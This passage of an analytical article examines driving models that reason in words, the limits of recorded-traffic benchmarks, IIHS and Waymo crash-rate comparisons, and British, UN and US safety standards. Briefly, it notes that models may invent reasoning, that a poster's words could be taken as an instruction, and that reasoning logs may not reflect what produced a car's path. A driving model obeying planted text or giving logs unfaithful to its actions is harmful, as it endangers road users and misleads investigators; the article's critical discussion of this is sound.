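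The delay matters less for many context cues. A queue outside a school or a row of cones is usually in view for several seconds, so a car could begin slowing before it reaches the first parked vehicle. Such cues suit a design like Waymo's, which pairs a slow model with a fast one, if the slow model's conclusions reach the planner in time.

A model may also invent details. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the smaller models often either make up their reasoning or plan unreasonable paths. An invented pedestrian could make a car brake hard on a clear road, and an invented green light would be more dangerous. A model that reads text in the street can also be misled, for instance by treating the words on a poster as an instruction.

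When a model's written reasoning and the car's path disagree as often as they did in the German tests, the reasoning log may not describe what produced the path. Investigators studying why a car mishandled a cue would be safer treating the log as one piece of evidence and testing it, for example by removing the cones from the recorded images and checking whether the path changes.

### Recorded traffic does not react

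The KITScenes and nuReasoning tests both use recordings, so a model's plan can't change what anyone else in the scene does. If the planned path cuts in front of a cyclist, the recorded cyclist rides on as before. The tests therefore can't reproduce misunderstandings like the one in Brown's video, where the family at the kerb jumped back because the car had stopped, waited and then set off.

Wagner and colleagues argue that other drivers' reactions matter little over short periods, because a surprised driver needs about 1.5 seconds to respond and the brakes another 0.2. This would be reasonable for a three-second test, but theirs lasts five seconds, which leaves other drivers more than three seconds to react. They also compared their scores with results from a simulator in which other vehicles do respond, and found a correlation of 0.59. That is better than the older distance measure achieved,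 but the scores are still far from a perfect substitute for the simulator.

A five-second test also cannot show whether a model would keep waiting behind a school bus for a minute, or still follow an officer's signal after a truck blocks the officer from view. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot measure how a car recovers from its own small errors, which can add up over a longer drive.

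### Models in developers' own cars

Waymo says its cars use a Gemini-trained model, but it is not a full vision-language-action model because another component proposes the path. In Waymo's example of the burning vehicle, the model shows the kind of judgment needed for a flooded road or a street full of police cars. But one example chosen by Waymo cannot show how often the model gets such scenes right, or how much weight the planner gives the model's conclusions.

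Other companies have published research. Motional supplied nuReasoning's recordings and some of its authors, Nvidia has released its Alpamayo models, and the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi is behind OneVL. *UniUGP* comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. These publications show that developers take the approach seriously, but a company's cars may not use the model it published.

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes and tried to pass a traffic break months after the company had described its Gemini-trained model. The model may have misinterpreted those scenes, produced its output too late, or been right but had too little influence on the planner. Waymo could find out by replaying the recordings. If it published the results, outsiders would learn more about reasoning in words than they would from another benchmark score.

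## Crash rates and the standard of a careful driver

Waymo's defenders can answer cases like these with the strong argument that its cars crash far less often than people do. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers.

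### How the insurance institute counted crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until June 2025, they had to report even trivial ones, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so comparing their raw crash totals with Waymo's would be unfair to Waymo.

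Teoh and colleagues reviewed 1,692 company records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. They judged for each whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

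They compared these with police-reported crashes among all drivers in the same four urban areas and years, including those who were drunk, tired or distracted. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
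| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Crashes with an injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Running into the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 76% lower |
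| Hitting a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |

Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the study, and people drove about 222 billion. Chance cannot plausibly explain the overall gap in crash rates, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower for Waymo. The mix of cities does not explain it either, because weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city only changes the result to 67% lower.

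The estimates in the smaller rows are much less certain. For pedestrians, the interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher, which is too wide to show whether Waymos hit fewer of them. The judgments about what people would report are also subjective, and the human figure for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo did not operate. The paper is a preprint that IIHS has submitted to a journal. Its data end in December 2024, before the school bus violations, the Santa Monica collision and the freeway entries.

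### Waymo's later figures

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It had about 3 crashes of the more serious kind, where the human rate would have produced about 58. Waymo also counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93, which largely fills the gap in the IIHS study.

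The human rate in this comparison is an estimate. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because people crash more often on dense streets. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. For San Francisco this gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. The size of Waymo's advantage depends a good deal on the comparison group, but its injury rate in the city was still 76% below Teoh and colleagues' human rate.

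Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries, because nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also down by 82%.

Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, or about 6 per 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only 2 over that distance, a fleet with the human rate would have 2 or fewer by chance about 6% of the time.

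Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not handle the challenging situations that people face. This inference is fair for dangers that are common and often end in a crash, such as another driver running a red light, but weak for situations that are rare or seldom cause a crash.

### What the average leaves out

Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in March 2026. Over a year at that mileage, Waymo's injury rate implies about 139 injury crashes, and the human rate implies about 784. If Waymo's cars also hit ten children a year beside stopped school buses, the total would rise to 149. Waymo's advantage would fall only from 82% to 81%, although most people would consider ten such collisions a scandal.

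Crash rates leave out many of the failures described earlier. If a car blocks an ambulance and the patient gets worse, the incident isn't counted because there was no crash. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone slightly lowers the crash rate, because it adds miles without a crash. The freeway entries are also left out, and even a collision there would not have counted, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

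Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so old miles may be a poor guide to how the current cars drive. Waymo acknowledges that it pools miles from many software versions, because separating them would make the results less certain. Most of the miles are recent, which reduces this problem. But a new version that mishandles one kind of scene could be on the road for months before the pooled crash rate showed it.

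### Twenty passes without a collision

Waymo has often pointed out that its cars hit nobody when they passed stopped school buses. Take 20 such passes, roughly Austin's total in early December 2025, and let q be the chance that any one of them ends in a collision. If the passes are independent and equally risky, the chance of no collision in 20 is (1 − q)²⁰. The highest risk still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the value of q that makes this equal to 5%:

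q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

Twenty passes without a collision therefore cannot rule out a collision rate of one in every seven or eight passes. After 100 passes without a collision, the upper limit on that rate would be 3%, and after 1,000 it would be 0.3%. Letting cars pass buses would be a bad way to collect that evidence.

The real risk is almost certainly far below 14%. If 14% of the estimated 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States ended in a collision, there would be about 5.9 million collisions, as many as all the crashes police recorded nationwide in 2022. The risk also varies from pass to pass, and nearly all of it comes from the few passes when a child is in the road or about to enter it, as in at least one of the Austin cases.

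### Safer on average, or careful each time

This dispute involves two standards. Under the first, a self-driving car should crash less than human drivers do on average. Under the second, it should be as careful as a competent driver in each situation. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people drive and how well a person could drive, and consider it legitimate to compare self-driving cars with either. They add that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

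In an average crash rate, good driving in some situations can offset bad driving in others. A self-driving car that avoids the crashes people cause by drinking or speeding could illegally pass every stopped school bus it meets and still have a better crash record than most people. Traffic law doesn't let people offset violations this way, so a driver with a clean 30-year record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

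The Waymo in Santa Monica does well under the first standard, because many people would have hit the girl harder. The second standard also covers the car's speed before she appeared, which Waymo's model of an attentive driver leaves out.

IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* describes 2020 research estimating that cars that perceive better than people and never become incapacitated would prevent only about a third of crashes. Preventing the rest would require programming that puts safety first. Waymo's reduction in crashes is about twice the IIHS estimate, although the two studies measured different things. Its cars are probably more cautious than people in some respects, such as keeping to speed limits, but they could be more cautious in others.

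### British, international and American rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes both standards. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall. A vehicle must also be able to travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ignoring a police officer's signal to stop would therefore count against a car even if it hit nobody. A car passing a school queue at 17 mph would be within the speed limit, so it would be judged by whether a careful driver would have gone slower.

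British courts already deal with that question when they try people for careless driving. They consider the circumstances the driver could be expected to know about, which would include the time of day and the school. But the 2024 Act refers to a level of safety, and a company could argue that this means the average record of careful drivers over many journeys. In that case, a car could again miss a cue and still meet the standard on average. Much will depend on how the government words and applies the principles.

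A United Nations forum adopted international rules for self-driving vehicles in June 2026. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, and the UN expected it to take effect in about a month (UN News, 2026). However, a treaty notice dated 30 July still listed it as a draft (United Nations, 2026). It will bind the countries that do not object, from a date set in the text.

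The forum also worked on a parallel global technical regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the January draft, which required driving "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" and freedom from unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what a manufacturer must provide:

- a system for managing safety within the company
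- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle can do all the driving safely
- monitoring and reports after the vehicles are on the road.

Under this approach, an assessor could ask whether the company had considered a queue outside a school, what its tests showed and what it did after a failure. The assessor would still have to decide what a careful driver does there. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), experts were drafting guidance on interpretation and evidence for a meeting in September 2026.

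The United States has no comparable rule yet. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, reports that on 30 July NHTSA announced work on a first national performance standard for automated vehicles, including a three-year, $5 million partnership with an engineering consortium. The agency is also updating its guidance on emergency responders, remote assistance and what cars do after a crash. It has not yet published a test, so it is unclear how the standard would treat a missed cue.

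NHTSA can already act without waiting for a collision. In Waymo's school bus and freeway recalls, dangerous behaviour counted as a safety defect, whatever the fleet's average crash rate. But a recall comes after cars have failed on public roads, while a performance standard could require companies to test for the failure first. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would have NHTSA write minimum standards within two years for how cars support emergency crews. This would turn the concern in the agency's July letter into binding rules, but only for emergency scenes.

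### How to test judgement

One possible test would present the same road twice, once with a context cue and once without it.

| Scene with the cue | Matching scene without it | What a careful driver does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Cars queuing outside a school at 8:30 a.m. | The same queue on a Sunday | Passes more slowly or further away |
| A patrol car weaving across a freeway | A slow truck changing lanes | Stays behind it |
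| Police tape lying across a closed road | Plastic litter on an open road | Waits or turns round |
| A person crouching by the front wheel | A person standing on the sidewalk | Stays still until the space under the car is clear |

The comparison would show whether the cue changed the driving. A car that slowed equally in both school scenes might be cautious everywhere. If the car slowed in neither, the examiner could use its logs to find out whether it missed the cue, misunderstood it or gave it too little weight.

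Deciding how large the change should be is harder. In the earlier example of a hidden pedestrian, the highest safe speed ranged from 9 to 27 mph. Examiners could have a group of skilled drivers take the same course and use their speeds as a guide, but those drivers would also choose different speeds. A low speed limit for every such scene would be simple to enforce, but it would replace judgement with another rule.

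A company could also train its software for the published scenes, so examiners would have to vary them and keep some secret. Even then, they could test only a small share of the situations a fleet encounters. A short driving test works for people partly because the examiner can assume broad general understanding. A person who stops for a school bus can also be expected to make sense of a fire hose, but software may handle one and not the other.

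An opinion piece in Streetsblog proposes that manufacturers identify high-risk situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary road conditions, then demonstrate what the car does in each and what happens when its confidence drops. This would be useful for police signals and construction zones, which are well-known problems. It would help less when the car is wrong but its confidence stays high, as may have happened with the Waymos that drove into closed lanes.

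### The cost of waiting

Holding self-driving cars to too high a standard could also hurt people. Waymo (2026) estimated in March that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every 8 days. It also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record.

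This is a good argument against taking every car off the road until it understands every cue. It is weaker against the narrower steps that most critics have proposed, but even those could lead to more crashes. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating for about eight hours on school days. Waymo's cars averaged roughly 260,000 miles a week there between the start of 2025 and June 2026, and perhaps a quarter of those miles fell within those hours. If average human drivers had driven that quarter instead, there would have been one extra serious-injury crash every two and a half school years, based on Waymo's figures.

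The cars were passing about 1.5 buses a week that autumn. On these rough numbers, the pause would have prevented more serious injuries than it caused only if at least one pass in 135 seriously injured someone. That rate is hard to believe, since it would mean the 42 million passes a year cause some 300,000 serious injuries. Injury counts alone therefore give little support to a full pause, but they do support less drastic measures, such as routing cars around bus stops.

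Reimer thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that an expanding service has to be "magnitudes safer". Waymo may already be that much safer for some serious crashes on city streets. Its cars can keep that advantage while learning to wait for a bus, so once a developer knows how to fix the behaviour, it can meet both the crash-rate standard and the standard of a careful driver. Until then, it has to make a difficult choice about whether to add more miles, which would prevent some injuries but also repeat a known mistake.

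### Which companies' failures become public

Waymo's failures make up most of the public record partly because its cars drive so much. Suppose company A drives 4 million miles a week and makes one visible mistake per million miles, while company B drives 100,000 miles a week and makes five per million. A would make four visible mistakes a week, and B would make one every two weeks. A would look eight times worse in news reports, even though B makes five times as many mistakes per mile.

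Outsiders usually can't correct for this, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage or fleet size. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but they couldn't tell whether either company's crash rate was high or low. Waymo does publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate, which also gives its critics more evidence to use.

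In a June 2026 letter, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized the reporting rules (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details as confidential. They also objected to how Tesla promotes Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. Tesla counts a crash against the system if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. Tesla's figure would therefore exclude a crash in which the driver took control ten seconds before impact.

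According to the letter, former Tesla workers who labelled driving videos described a car passing a school bus with its stop arm out and near misses with children. Incidents like these don't enter the federal crash data. When a supervising driver brakes in time, the mistake may leave no public trace, whereas bystanders can film a driverless Waymo that stops across a street and stays there. Local conditions, such as Austin's school bus cameras, also affect which mistakes become public.

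Smart Cities Dive reports that Adkins wants people to judge the technology by "consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by one viral video. Such data exist for crashes, at least for Waymo, but a video may be the only public evidence that a car blocked an ambulance or drove past police tape.

Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report traffic violations, unplanned stops, interference with emergency vehicles, and mileage. NHTSA says its current system is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies. The senators' proposal would make comparisons between companies fairer, but comparing them by mileage alone would still be crude, because a fleet that drives mostly at night meets few school buses.
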